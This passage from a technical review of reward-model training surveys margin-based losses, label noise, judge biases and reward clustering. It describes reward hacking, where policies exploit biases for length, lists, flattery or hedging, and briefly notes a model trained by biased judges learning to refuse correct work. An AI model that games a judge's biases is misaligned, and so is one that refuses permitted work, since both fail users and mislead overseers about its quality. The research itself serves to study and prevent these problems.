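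### Evidence from optimized models

The tests above don't show whether a policy could exploit these reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues trained no policies. Wang and colleagues trained DPO policies with the ordinary, margin and weighted losses, but compared only the finished models. These models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with confidence intervals of about three points on either side.

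MMPO tests overoptimization most directly. Kim, Seo and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. They used each reward model for best-of-n selection on MT-bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. With ordinary reward models, the score peaked at n = 64, and for the smaller model it fell slightly by n = 256. With reward models trained on matched probabilities, the score was still rising at n = 256, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats.

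This suggests that matching the margin makes a reward model harder to exploit. But GPT-4 both supplied the training scores and evaluated the selected responses, so the test can detect errors the reward model made in learning GPT-4's preferences, but not errors in the preferences themselves.

Kim, Seo and colleagues also trained policies directly on the pairs. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 7.53 on MT-bench with MMPO and 7.40 with ordinary DPO. With a dataset of Reddit answers scored by user votes, DPO lowered the MT-bench score from 6.84 to 6.49, while MMPO raised it to 7.23. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback scored 7.58 with MMPO and 7.41 with DPO.

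In a test of overfitting, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained for three passes through UltraFeedback. During the third pass, DPO's reward gap on validation pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell. MMPO's gap stayed moderate and its score improved, though it had scored poorly after the first pass. These results are consistent with DPO's unbounded loss causing harm in long training runs.

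A finite target alone did not produce the gain. When every pair had the same soft label, the score was 7.12, below that of DPO with hard labels. The variation in targets between pairs therefore seems to matter. The small differences on UltraFeedback call for caution, though, because removing the 6% of pairs with equal scores lowered DPO's result from 7.40 to 6.93. Either those ties were unusually valuable or the results vary considerably between runs.

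Fisch and colleagues analysed how far DPO can drift towards responses outside the data. If each response appears in only one pair and the policy can set every response's probability separately, the loss is at its lowest whenever the losers have zero probability and the winners have any probability above zero.

They show how training can lead there in a simplified model that picks each word independently. If the winner is "the Moon orbits Earth" and the loser is "the Moon circles Earth", three of the four words are the same, so DPO learns only to favour "orbits" over "circles". As training raises the probability of "orbits", it lowers the probability of the winner's other words, and "orbits orbits orbits orbits" becomes more likely than the winning sentence. The problem is worst when two responses are nearly identical. Real language models take word order into account, so the example illustrates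 a mechanism rather than a typical result.

Regression gives the ratio of the two probabilities a finite target. But as with IPO, the proof that regression reaches the intended policy assumes that the data cover every possible response, so the policy may still drift.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries, using PaLM 2-XS for all the policies and reward models. An oracle reward model relabelled the data and served as the gold reward. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full dataset. When the longer summary won half the time or less, regression on a reward model's margins achieved a significantly higher gold reward than DPO or IPO. It also beat both when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time.

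The reward model in these runs learned from the same binary labels as DPO, so regression had no extra information about quality. Its advantage must come from putting a reward model between the labels and the policy, which Azar and colleagues had suggested would help. On a dialogue dataset with no added bias, the advantage disappeared, with regression and DPO each winning 48.2% of direct comparisons.

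Fisch and colleagues used validation data to select checkpoints and compared the gold rewards of the selected policies. Their main results therefore show which method ended up better, but not how the proxy and gold rewards diverged during training.

### When the margin is wrong

Judge errors that leave the winner unchanged do not affect a binary label. If two responses deserve scores of 7 and 6 but the judge gives them 10 and 6, the binary label is still correct, while regression trains the policy towards a gap of 4 instead of 1. The main objection to using margins is that the policy learns the judge's calibration errors as well as its wrong verdicts.

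Large errors can also outweigh many correct judgments. Consider ten similar pairs, each with a concise answer that deserves one point more than a padded one. The judge scores nine pairs correctly but gives the padded answer 10 and the concise one 0 in the tenth. If the model learns a single reward gap for all ten pairs, regression fits the average margin, $(9 \times 1 - 10)/10 = -0.1$, which favours the padded answer. Binary labels give a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in favour of the concise answer, which exaggerates the true gap of 1 but keeps the right order. Strength weights of 1 and 3 give $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and matched probabilities with $\gamma = 1$ give 0.65, so both also favour the concise answer.

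The objection is therefore strongest against squared-error regression. But when the judge's mistake is small, matching and regression can do less harm than hard labels. If the judge wrongly prefers a padded answer by 0.1 points, matching and regression train toward a gap of only 0.1, while training on an ordinary hard label widens the gap without limit unless other pairs contradict that preference.

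Which effect dominates depends on where the judge makes its mistakes. Wang and colleagues argue that weighting by preference strength should reduce the effect of labelling errors, because people mislabel slight preferences more often than strong ones. Consistent with this, the final helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with raters on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs in the helpfulness test set but only 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones. An AI judge with a consistent bias may behave differently. If it overrates length, for example, it could give its widest margins to the most padded answers.

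One reply to the objection is to train several reward models and hope they make different mistakes. Fisch and colleagues trained five on subsets of the data in which longer summaries won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. For each batch of examples, the policy learned from the reward model whose reward gaps were closest to its own. This ensemble generally did best when the training data favoured short summaries, and the policy often matched reward models with the opposite length bias.

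The ensemble worked because the researchers knew which bias to vary. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no improvement. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) also criticize the method for requiring carefully constructed ensembles. They instead combine regression on one reward model's margins with learning from preference labels, so the policy depends on that model's calibration.

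Fisch and colleagues combine the ensemble with pessimism, which means choosing the policy that improves most on the reference policy under the least favourable plausible reward model. A response that only one reward model overrates then gains little. Too small a set of reward models may not contain a good one, but if the set is too large, almost any change will score worse under some model, and the policy will stay close to where it started.

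In practice, they approximate pessimism by adding $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ to the regression loss. This reverses the usual order of the two policies, so the penalty becomes very large if the trained policy almost stops producing responses that were common under the reference policy, which discourages the drift that regression alone allows. Ordinary DPO with the same penalty did no better than the regression methods, so the reward model's finite targets seem to have contributed more than pessimism did.

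Learned thresholds can protect against raters who use "much better" too freely. Ordinal regression can assign that level a smaller reward gap, whereas a fixed margin of 3 would preserve the exaggeration. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by moving between 25% and 100% of the labels up or down one level at random. The RewardBench average ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% with this noise, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Shifts in random directions largely cancel out, though, even if the paper calls the noise systematic. The thresholds are also the same for every pair, so if a judge exaggerates only when an answer is padded, they can't correct those labels without also changing what "much better" means for answers that deserve it.

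## Near-ties, random label errors and systematic judge bias

Binary labels are least reliable when two responses are almost equally good. Suppose a judge's score equals a response's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, drawn separately for each response. The noise in the score margin then has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. If one response is truly better by $\Delta$, the judge ranks the pair wrongly with probability

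$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{0.5\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The error rate is about 39% for a true gap of 0.2, 8% for a gap of 1 and 0.2% for a gap of 2.

When the judge ranks the closest of these pairs wrongly, its average margin is only 0.5 points. If one point equals one unit of reward, a soft label for that margin would give the wrong response a 62% chance of being better, whereas a thresholded label would give it 100%. The judge's scores for two equally good responses also differ by 0.56 points on average. Because of this tendency, called oversensitivity, a thresholded label would mark one response as better when neither is.

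Errors on near-ties are common, but each one does little harm. If half the pairs in a dataset have a true gap of 0.2 and half have a gap of 2, the judge mislabels about 20% of all pairs, and the response it wrongly prefers is worse by 0.21 on average. Flipping 20% of the labels at random would produce the same error rate, but the wrongly preferred response would be worse by 1.1 on average, making the errors about five times as misleading.

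Human raters face near-ties too. In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on training with human feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found pairs of responses that differed only in punctuation or by a few characters. They told raters to mark one response in such a pair as "slightly better", a label that accounted for about 18% of the preferences. In training, they treated these labels like any others.

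### A bias that always points the same way

Now suppose the judge has no random noise but adds 0.3 points to any response with a bulleted list. A response with a list that is truly 0.2 points worse than a rival without one scores 0.1 higher and wins every comparison. A soft label would give it only a 0.525 probability of being better. With the random noise from the earlier example added, it would win only 56% of repeated comparisons.

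The closer two responses are in quality, the more often a judge's bias determines the label. Suppose a judge biased toward lists compares list responses with plain ones that are equally good on average, and the differences in quality within pairs are normally distributed. The judge picks the list response 62% of the time if those differences have a standard deviation of 1, and 93% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.2.

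A reward model that can only detect whether a response contains a list would learn a list bonus of 0.48 from the first set of thresholded labels and 2.6 from the second. Regression on the score margins would give 0.3 for both sets. A reward model that also detects quality can keep the list bonus in proportion to the weight it gives quality, because a scaled-up copy of the judge's scores fits every label. Thresholding therefore exaggerates a bias most when the pairs are close and the reward model misses the other differences between them.

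*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of error by writing the judge's score $J$ as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the combined effect of biases such as a taste for length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is noise. It describes reward hacking as optimization pressure that accumulates on $B$ instead of on true quality. Nothing in the text of a response predicts $\epsilon$, so errors on similar pairs tend to cancel. $B$ does depend on the text, which means that a reward model can learn it and a policy can produce more of whatever raises it.

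Afsharrad and colleagues measured how well random errors cancel by replacing some of their preference labels with arbitrary ones. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were arbitrary, 75.7% when half were, and 72.2% when three quarters were. It fell to about chance only when every label was arbitrary.

Reinforcement learning seems to separate the two kinds of error in a similar way. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that structured false negatives, correct answers that a judge rejects in a consistent pattern, generalize in the trained model. If several judges share such an error, a jury of them keeps it, and the trained model learns to refuse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play against judges without reference answers produced plausible but wrong responses that also fooled models from other families.

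Moderate biases can accompany large changes in a model's output. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time, compared with 64% and 63% for the simulated annotators. Best-of-16 selection with a reward model roughly doubled the average response length, from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the extra text was probably useful, since people also preferred the selected responses.

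The harm depends on whether the policy can keep increasing the bonus. The judge in the example adds 0.3 points once for a list, so exploiting it can lower a response's true quality by at most 0.3 points. A bonus for every extra word has no such limit, and a policy can keep lengthening its answers after the additions start to make them worse.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually simulate labelling errors by flipping a fixed share of labels at random. Dubois and colleagues did so in AlpacaFarm with a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made by prompting GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, in different ways. They trained reward models based on LLaMA 7B with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels flipped, then used the models for best-of-n selection. They measured quality by the simulated win rate against Davinci003, without flipping any labels in the evaluation.

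Among the flip rates tested, 25% was the lowest that produced overoptimization, and the effect grew roughly in step with the rate. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n, whether the labels came from the whole pool or from a single GPT-4 prompt. Disagreement among the annotators was therefore not enough to cause a decline in this setting.

People also evaluated models trained with reinforcement learning on simulated labels. The model trained on consistent labels from one GPT-4 prompt beat Davinci003 in 50% of comparisons. The model trained on the pool's labels with 25% flips won 43%, about the same as its 44% before that training. The two sets of labels also differed in other ways, so the flips may not explain the whole gap.

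AlpacaFarm's simulated win rate is not a gold reward, because the annotators that evaluated the responses had the same preferences as those that labelled the training data. The steady improvement without label flips shows that the reward model imitated its annotators well, but a policy could have been exploiting those annotators throughout.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a separate 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on those labels, with or without flipping some of them. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy using best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, and using PPO, which ran for 3,000 steps in most runs.

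With 25% of labels flipped, the gold reward under a single proxy rose and then fell. Under PPO, preventing this decline required a KL penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced the final gold reward. The researchers then trained five proxies on the same labels with different random seeds, and either used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Both methods prevented the decline under best-of-n, and under PPO they did so with a KL penalty of only 0.01. Averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization under best-of-n with flipped labels. The ensembles still helped with 35% of labels flipped.

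Ensembles improved the final best-of-n gold reward by up to about 30% when no labels were flipped and 75% when 25% were flipped. This is consistent with ensembles helping more with random errors than with systematic ones. Models trained from different seeds can respond differently to random flips, and penalizing their disagreement steers the policy away from the outputs they disagree on. If the original labels favour lists, all five models will probably learn to favour them too, leaving no disagreement to penalize.

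*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a lower flip rate of 15%. The proxy had 1.1 billion parameters, the gold model that labeled its training data had 8 billion, and the policy optimized against the proxy had 7 billion. The paper's method estimates which next words are plausible given the reward model's training data, and assigns the lowest possible value to any others that the policy chooses. The flips lowered the gold reward for every method tested, but the paper's method still did best and continued to limit overoptimization.

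### Why error-free labels can also lead to overoptimization

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found overoptimization even with labels that always matched the gold reward. The best-of-n experiments differ in the size of the reward models and in how much selection they applied.

| Experiment | Reward model size | Largest n (KL divergence) | Overoptimization without flips | Overoptimization with 25% flips |
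|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3 million to 3 billion | 60,000 (10 nats) | Yes | Not tested |
| Dubois and colleagues | 7 billion | 1,024 (5.9 nats) | Not seen | Yes |
| Coste and colleagues | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 12,500 (8.4 nats) | Difficult to observe | Yes |

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger proxies deteriorated more slowly. AlpacaFarm's reward model was larger than any of theirs, and its best-of-n runs stopped at a much lower KL divergence, so they may have ended before the peak. Coste and colleagues used small proxies, so size cannot explain their result. They suggested that overoptimization was hard to observe because their range of n was limited, but 8.4 nats is close to 10, and differences in data and underlying models may also have contributed.

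Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. In the behaviour-supported experiments, ordinary PPO overoptimized without any flipped labels. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of comparisons involving responses similar to its training data, but on only 58–62% of those involving unfamiliar responses. Unfamiliar responses also became more common as training went on. Overoptimization therefore does not require label errors, though they probably make it start earlier.

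One reason is that flips make a dataset less informative. Flipping a fraction $\eta$ of the labels multiplies the average difference between wins and losses by $1-2\eta$. To measure a slight preference equally well, developers then need about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels. That is 2.4 times as many at a flip rate of 17.5%, 4 times at 25% and 11 times at 35%. Gao and colleagues found that training proxies on less data led to lower gold rewards.

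In Gao and colleagues' analysis, independent noise in a proxy's scores did not make the gold reward fall, but flipped labels stop being independent noise once a reward model learns from them. A model trained on a label that wrongly favors a padded answer may overrate other padded answers, and it repeats the mistake whenever the policy produces one. More data during the reward model's training would have averaged the error out, but more optimization against the finished model leads the policy to produce more answers that trigger it.

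The flip experiments also differ from real labelling in flipping obvious comparisons as often as near-ties, so a 25% flip rate is probably more damaging than a 25% error rate from a noisy judge. Sampled Bradley-Terry labels place errors more realistically, because they contradict the gold ranking mostly on close pairs. Neither kind of error represents systematic bias. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between labels and what people want as a further source of overoptimization that their experiment does not capture.

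### Losses that tolerate random flips

Because DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the reward gap in favour of the labelled winner, it pays most attention to pairs that contradict what the model has learned, including those with wrong labels. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, add a second term to reduce this effect:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(g) + \alpha\,\sigma(-g)\Big]$$

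With $\alpha = 14$, the paper's main setting, the weight is highest when the gap is near zero and falls to a quarter of its peak when the model strongly disagrees with the label.

The added term, $\ell(g) = \sigma(-g)$, tolerates random flips because $\ell(g) + \ell(-g) = 1$. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(g) + \eta\,\ell(-g) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\ell(g)$$

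For any $\eta$ below one half, this is a positive multiple of the clean loss plus a constant, so the same model minimizes both. The logistic loss lacks this property. When 25% of labels are flipped, a preference probability of 0.88 becomes 0.69, and the reward gap that minimizes the logistic loss shrinks from 2 to 0.8.

The robust term $\sigma(-g)$ recovers the correct ranking but, like thresholding, discards the strength of the preference. It has no minimum at a finite gap, and Liang and colleagues prove that its best solution gives the likelier winner a probability of 1, even if the true probability is 0.525. They keep some of the DPO loss partly to reduce this effect.

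ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and creates replacement pairs from new responses. When 40% of the labels in a dataset of Reddit summaries were flipped, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 63.0% to 49.6% under DPO, but only from 79.0% to 75.8% under ROPO. On a dialogue dataset with the same flip rate, changing the loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering raised it to 88.1%.

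Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues study the family of losses for which $\ell(g) + \ell(-g)$ is constant in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. With no labels flipped, the win rate was 60.3% with DPO and 63.3% with the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-g)$. With 40% of labels flipped, the rates were 55.5% and 60.7%. GPT-4o-mini judged these comparisons, and GPT-4 judged those for ROPO. Neither paper tracks a gold reward as KL divergence grows, so the results show resistance to label errors but do not measure overoptimization directly.

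Liang and colleagues assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong, while Nishimori and colleagues allow the chance to depend on whether the better response comes first or second. Suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and a rater errs only when the second is better, 40% of the time. If the order is randomly swapped after labeling, the error rate becomes 8% whether the better response comes first or second. Both papers require error rates below one half.

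Random noise in a judge's scores meets that requirement on every pair, because even a near-tie gets the right label more often than not, but a shared bias can violate it. If the noiseless judge prefers the list response when it is worse by 0.2, the error rate for that pair is 100%, and a robust loss learns the wrong preference just as an ordinary one does. Nishimori and colleagues mention a rater who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3's regardless of quality. That rater is wrong whenever the GPT-3 response is better, and their guarantee does not cover such pairs. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes the same error rate for every pair, although raters mislabel similar responses more often.

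Filtering by loss could even strengthen a bias. Once the model has learned that responses with lists win, a correct label in favour of a plain response has a high loss and looks like a mistake. Automatic estimates of label noise may miss the same bias. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used a program called Cleanlab to find suspect labels and flagged 6.1% of the AI-labelled pairs in UltraFeedback, far below the 20–40% that Liang and colleagues cite for preference data in general. Cleanlab looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, so it is unlikely to flag labels that reflect a bias the model has learned.

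Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the judge. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) models the judge's systematic departures from human preferences separately and chooses the comparisons that reveal the most about those preferences after accounting for the departures. On archived data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of AI responses, this method tended to help more when the bias and the preferences were harder to separate. But an inaccurate description of the bias could change which comparisons looked best, so developers need to know roughly what the judge gets wrong.

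### What dropping near-ties removes

A simpler precaution is to discard pairs with a small score margin, as the LLM-jp-4 developers do for helpfulness data. In the earlier example, where half the pairs have a true gap of 0.2 and half a gap of 2, a minimum margin of 1 point removes 83% of the close pairs and only 8% of the clear ones. The share of wrong labels in the dataset falls from about 20% to 4%. Of the close pairs that remain, 26% are still mislabeled, because a close pair passes the filter only when the noise in its scores is large.

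The same filter can make a bias more visible in the data. In the earlier example, a noiseless judge adds 0.3 for lists, and the pairs' quality differences have a standard deviation of 1. With a minimum margin of 1 point, a list response needs a true advantage of only 0.7 to stay in the data as a winner, while a plain response needs 1.3. Every remaining label is correct, but list responses win 71% of the remaining pairs, up from 62% before filtering. A reward model that relies on easy cues could therefore learn a stronger preference for lists from the filtered data than from the unfiltered data.

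Filtering also removes examples that limit the reward gap. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, labelled ties made reward models much less overconfident. A dataset of clear wins doesn't show when a difference is too small to matter. The best few of many sampled responses are usually close in quality, so training the policy repeatedly requires the kind of comparison that the filter removed.

Filtering may remove some prompts altogether. For example, Liang and colleagues note that their filter could drop a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination because its label is wrong. This is why they generate replacement pairs. Removing 20% or 30% of the data worked better than removing 10%, but they warn that removing a higher share would discard many good examples.

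## Rounding or ranking graded rewards during reinforcement learning

A policy's responses to one prompt often get nearly equal scores, and GRPO can turn the slight differences into full-sized updates. Some researchers therefore make the judge's scores coarser before training on them.

Suppose a judge that scores from 0 to 1 gives four responses 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.90. The group's standard deviation is about 0.04, so dividing by it, as GRPO does, multiplies every difference between scores by about 25. Scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 would produce the same advantages, although they describe three poor answers and a perfect one.

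The table compares these advantages with those from two coarser rewards. A response's win rate is the share of the other three responses it outscores.

| Judge's score | Advantage from raw scores | From win rates | From a cutoff at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.82 | −1.34 | −0.58 |
| 0.81 | −0.57 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| 0.82 | −0.32 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| 0.90 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.73 |

Ranking shrinks the outlier's advantage but enlarges the differences among the near-ties. The gap in advantage between the responses that scored 0.81 and 0.82 grows from 0.25 to 0.89. Training on raw scores makes the response that scored 0.82 less likely, while training on win rates makes it more likely. The cutoff removes the differences among the lower three responses and leaves the top one's advantage almost unchanged. This is ideal if the top response is better, but it offers no protection if the judge overrated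 that response.

The effect of rounding depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.815, the advantages become −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the gap between the two middle responses is about eight times as large as with raw scores. With a cutoff of 0.95, all four responses fail and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### Equal responses with unequal scores

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the main case for coarser rewards in *Discretizing Reward Models*. One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally good answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, but −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

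Benchmarks for reward models mostly miss this problem because they assume that one response in each comparison is better. Viswanathan and colleagues replace the usual accuracy figure with two measures. Let $u$ be a response's true quality, which takes whole-number levels, $r$ the judge's score, and $\epsilon$ a tolerance below which a difference in scores counts as a tie:

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

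$$S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Discriminative ability, $D$, is how often the judge scores a better response clearly higher. Specificity, $S$, is how often it treats equally good responses as equal, so low specificity means high oversensitivity.

Their theory assumes that a judge's score is a linear function of true quality plus an error, and that the error is always smaller than half the distance between two quality levels. Take that distance as the unit of reward, and suppose there are only two levels. Bad responses then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. If errors are spread evenly over their range, raw scores have

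$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S(\epsilon) = 1 - (1-\epsilon)^2$$

With no tolerance, the judge ranks every good response above every bad one but never gives two responses of equal quality the same score, so $D$ is 1, $S$ is 0 and their average is 1/2. A larger tolerance creates more ties, including some between good and bad responses. The average, $\frac{1}{2} + \epsilon - \frac{3}{4}\epsilon^2$, is highest at $\epsilon = 2/3$, where $D$ is 7/9, $S$ is 8/9 and their average is 5/6. A cutoff at 0.5 passes every good response and fails every bad one, so $D$ and $S$ both equal 1, a better result than raw scores give at any tolerance.

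This perfect result depends on placing the cutoff midway between the two levels. A cutoff at 1, in the middle of the good responses, fails half of them. Discriminative ability falls to 0.5, and two good responses get different rewards half the time. Finding the midpoint requires knowing the average score at each level of true quality.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, some bad responses outscore good ones, so no cutoff separates the two perfectly. Suppose the distance between quality levels is twice the standard deviation of the errors. Raw scores then rank 92% of good-bad pairs correctly and 8% wrongly. A cutoff at the midpoint ranks 71% correctly and 2.5% wrongly, and gives both responses the same reward in the remaining 27%. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the midpoint cutoff has a higher average of $D$ and $S$ than raw scores at every tolerance below one quality level,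 though the difference can be close to zero.

Viswanathan and colleagues describe the judge's errors as a function of the response that a policy can learn, and are most concerned about cases where the errors are easier to learn than true quality. Their theory therefore covers systematic biases, but only small ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular models. If such a bias raises a bad response's score from 0 to 0.7, rounding at a cutoff of 0.5 gives it the same reward as a good response and increases the judge's error from 0.7 to 1.

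### Clustering by the judge's uncertainty

Since developers don't know where the quality levels lie, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which score differences are too small to trust. Their method, reward clustering, works with an existing reward model, whereas the ordinal regression of Afsharrad and colleagues requires training a new one. For each group of responses, it has four steps:

1. Score each response, then score it four more times with a random 2% of the reward model's units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The spread of these scores is an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.
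2. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their scores really differ by less than $\Delta$, treating the uncertainty as normally distributed.
3. Merge responses into clusters, but only if this probability exceeds a minimum $p^*$ for every pair in the cluster.
4. Rank the clusters by their mean score, and use the rank as the reward for every response in the cluster.

If each score in the earlier example has an uncertainty of 0.02, and $\Delta = 0.05$ and $p^* = 0.8$, the responses that scored 0.80 and 0.82 have an 85% chance of being within 0.05 of each other, so they can share a cluster with the one that scored 0.81. For 0.82 and 0.90, the chance is only 14%. The rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 2, which give the same advantages as a cutoff at 0.85. Another group might have one, three or four clusters, so the rewards are coarse but not necessarily binary.

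Viswanathan and colleagues tested this on the part of RewardBench 2 whose prompts have several correct answers. They treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad, and set the tolerance at 10% of the spread of that prompt's scores. The table gives the average of discriminative ability and specificity in percent, with the two measures in brackets. The median cutoff passes responses that score above the median for their prompt.

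| Reward model | Raw scores | Median cutoff | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 (99.2, 42.4) | 64.0 (67.6, 60.4) | 74.9 (97.4, 52.5) |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 (98.1, 45.2) | 63.7 (67.3, 60.1) | 73.2 (96.0, 50.4) |
| GRM | 69.2 (97.0, 41.4) | 62.9 (66.5, 59.4) | 80.6 (82.6, 78.5) |
| ArmoRM | 64.4 (93.3, 35.4) | 62.2 (65.7, 58.7) | 70.7 (85.4, 56.0) |

Simple binarizing did worse than raw scores for all four reward models. The median cutoff improved specificity but lost about 30 points of discriminative ability. It passes about half the responses regardless of how many are correct, so in a group of eight it passes at least two wrong answers when only two are correct, and fails at least two correct answers when six are correct. Clustering had the highest average every time because it adapts the number and position of its boundaries to the scores.

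The advantage of clustering also depends on the measure. On the benchmark's own metric, clustering did worse than raw scores for every reward model, with results falling from 80.2 to 69.8 for Skywork V1 and from 67.7 to 45.1 for GRM. Part of that metric requires every correct answer to a prompt to outscore every wrong one, so a single cluster that mixes the two counts as a failure. Viswanathan and colleagues reasonably object that the metric tolerates oversensitivity, but giving ties and rankings equal weight in their own average is also a choice. In an appendix, Skywork V1 with the same number of dropout samples averages only 70.9, almost the same as with raw scores, so the gain may depend on other settings.

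The values of $\Delta$ and $p^*$ came from just 13 handwritten prompts with answers grouped by quality. They differ between reward models, with $\Delta$ set to 10 for the two Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM, so developers who use a different judge would have to tune them again. The dropout samples help only by estimating uncertainty, since averaging four of them without clustering did no better than a single raw score. Clustering made training about 15% slower.

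### Training on clustered rewards

In their most informative experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues gave a reward model a known bias. They trained it on pairs of responses to prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as formatting rules. In most pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, the two responses were equally correct, and the label favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These hedging pairs made up 10% of the data in one version and 20% in another. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on the reward model's scores, with three runs for each setting.

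With 20% hedging pairs, the policy trained on raw scores first got better at following instructions, then worse as it learned to hedge more. By step 112, its answer to a riddle was full of "possibly" and "possibly due to". With 10%, its correctness also declined, but less clearly. The policy trained on clustered rewards hedged only moderately and kept its ability to follow instructions. Clipping extreme scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

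Group normalization is a likely explanation. Once every response in a group follows the instructions, hedging is the main remaining difference in their scores, and GRPO scales up that small difference so that it affects training as much as a large one. If clustering puts all these responses together, they get the same reward and the prompt has no effect on the policy. Clustering presumably helped because the bonus for hedging was small compared with the penalty for failing the task.

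This experiment varied only how coarse the reward was, which is the comparison needed to test the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. The coarser reward led to less exploitation, so losing information can reduce reward hacking rather than worsen it when the lost information is mostly about the judge's bias.

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the same model with the four existing reward models. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from mathematics and instruction-following datasets, and the other half from real conversations with chatbots. They used two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds, then measured accuracy on three benchmarks with checkable answers. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they found no significant difference in the other 14. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model scored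 47.2 on it before this training.

| Reward model | Raw, weak KL penalty | Clusters, weak KL penalty | Raw, strong KL penalty | Clusters, strong KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Most of the large gains from clustering came from limiting how much training harmed the model. With GRM and a weak KL penalty, the model lost almost eight points when trained on raw scores and about one when trained on clustered rewards. With a strong penalty, the two gave nearly equal results. ArmoRM's raw scores made some runs collapse. Clustering largely prevented this, but the policy still ended below its starting accuracy.

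The claim that clustering never did significantly worse includes a case where its average accuracy was much lower. With Skywork V2 and a strong penalty, clustering averaged 18 points lower because one of the three runs collapsed. The difference did not count as significant because the collapse raised the standard deviation to 28 points. All the experiments used one base model and one training algorithm. They compared clustering with raw scores and clipping, so the median cutoff's poor benchmark results are the only evidence here about simple binary rewards.

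### Ranking the responses in a group

Ranking has been tested in image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. With HPSv2 as the judge, the score kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

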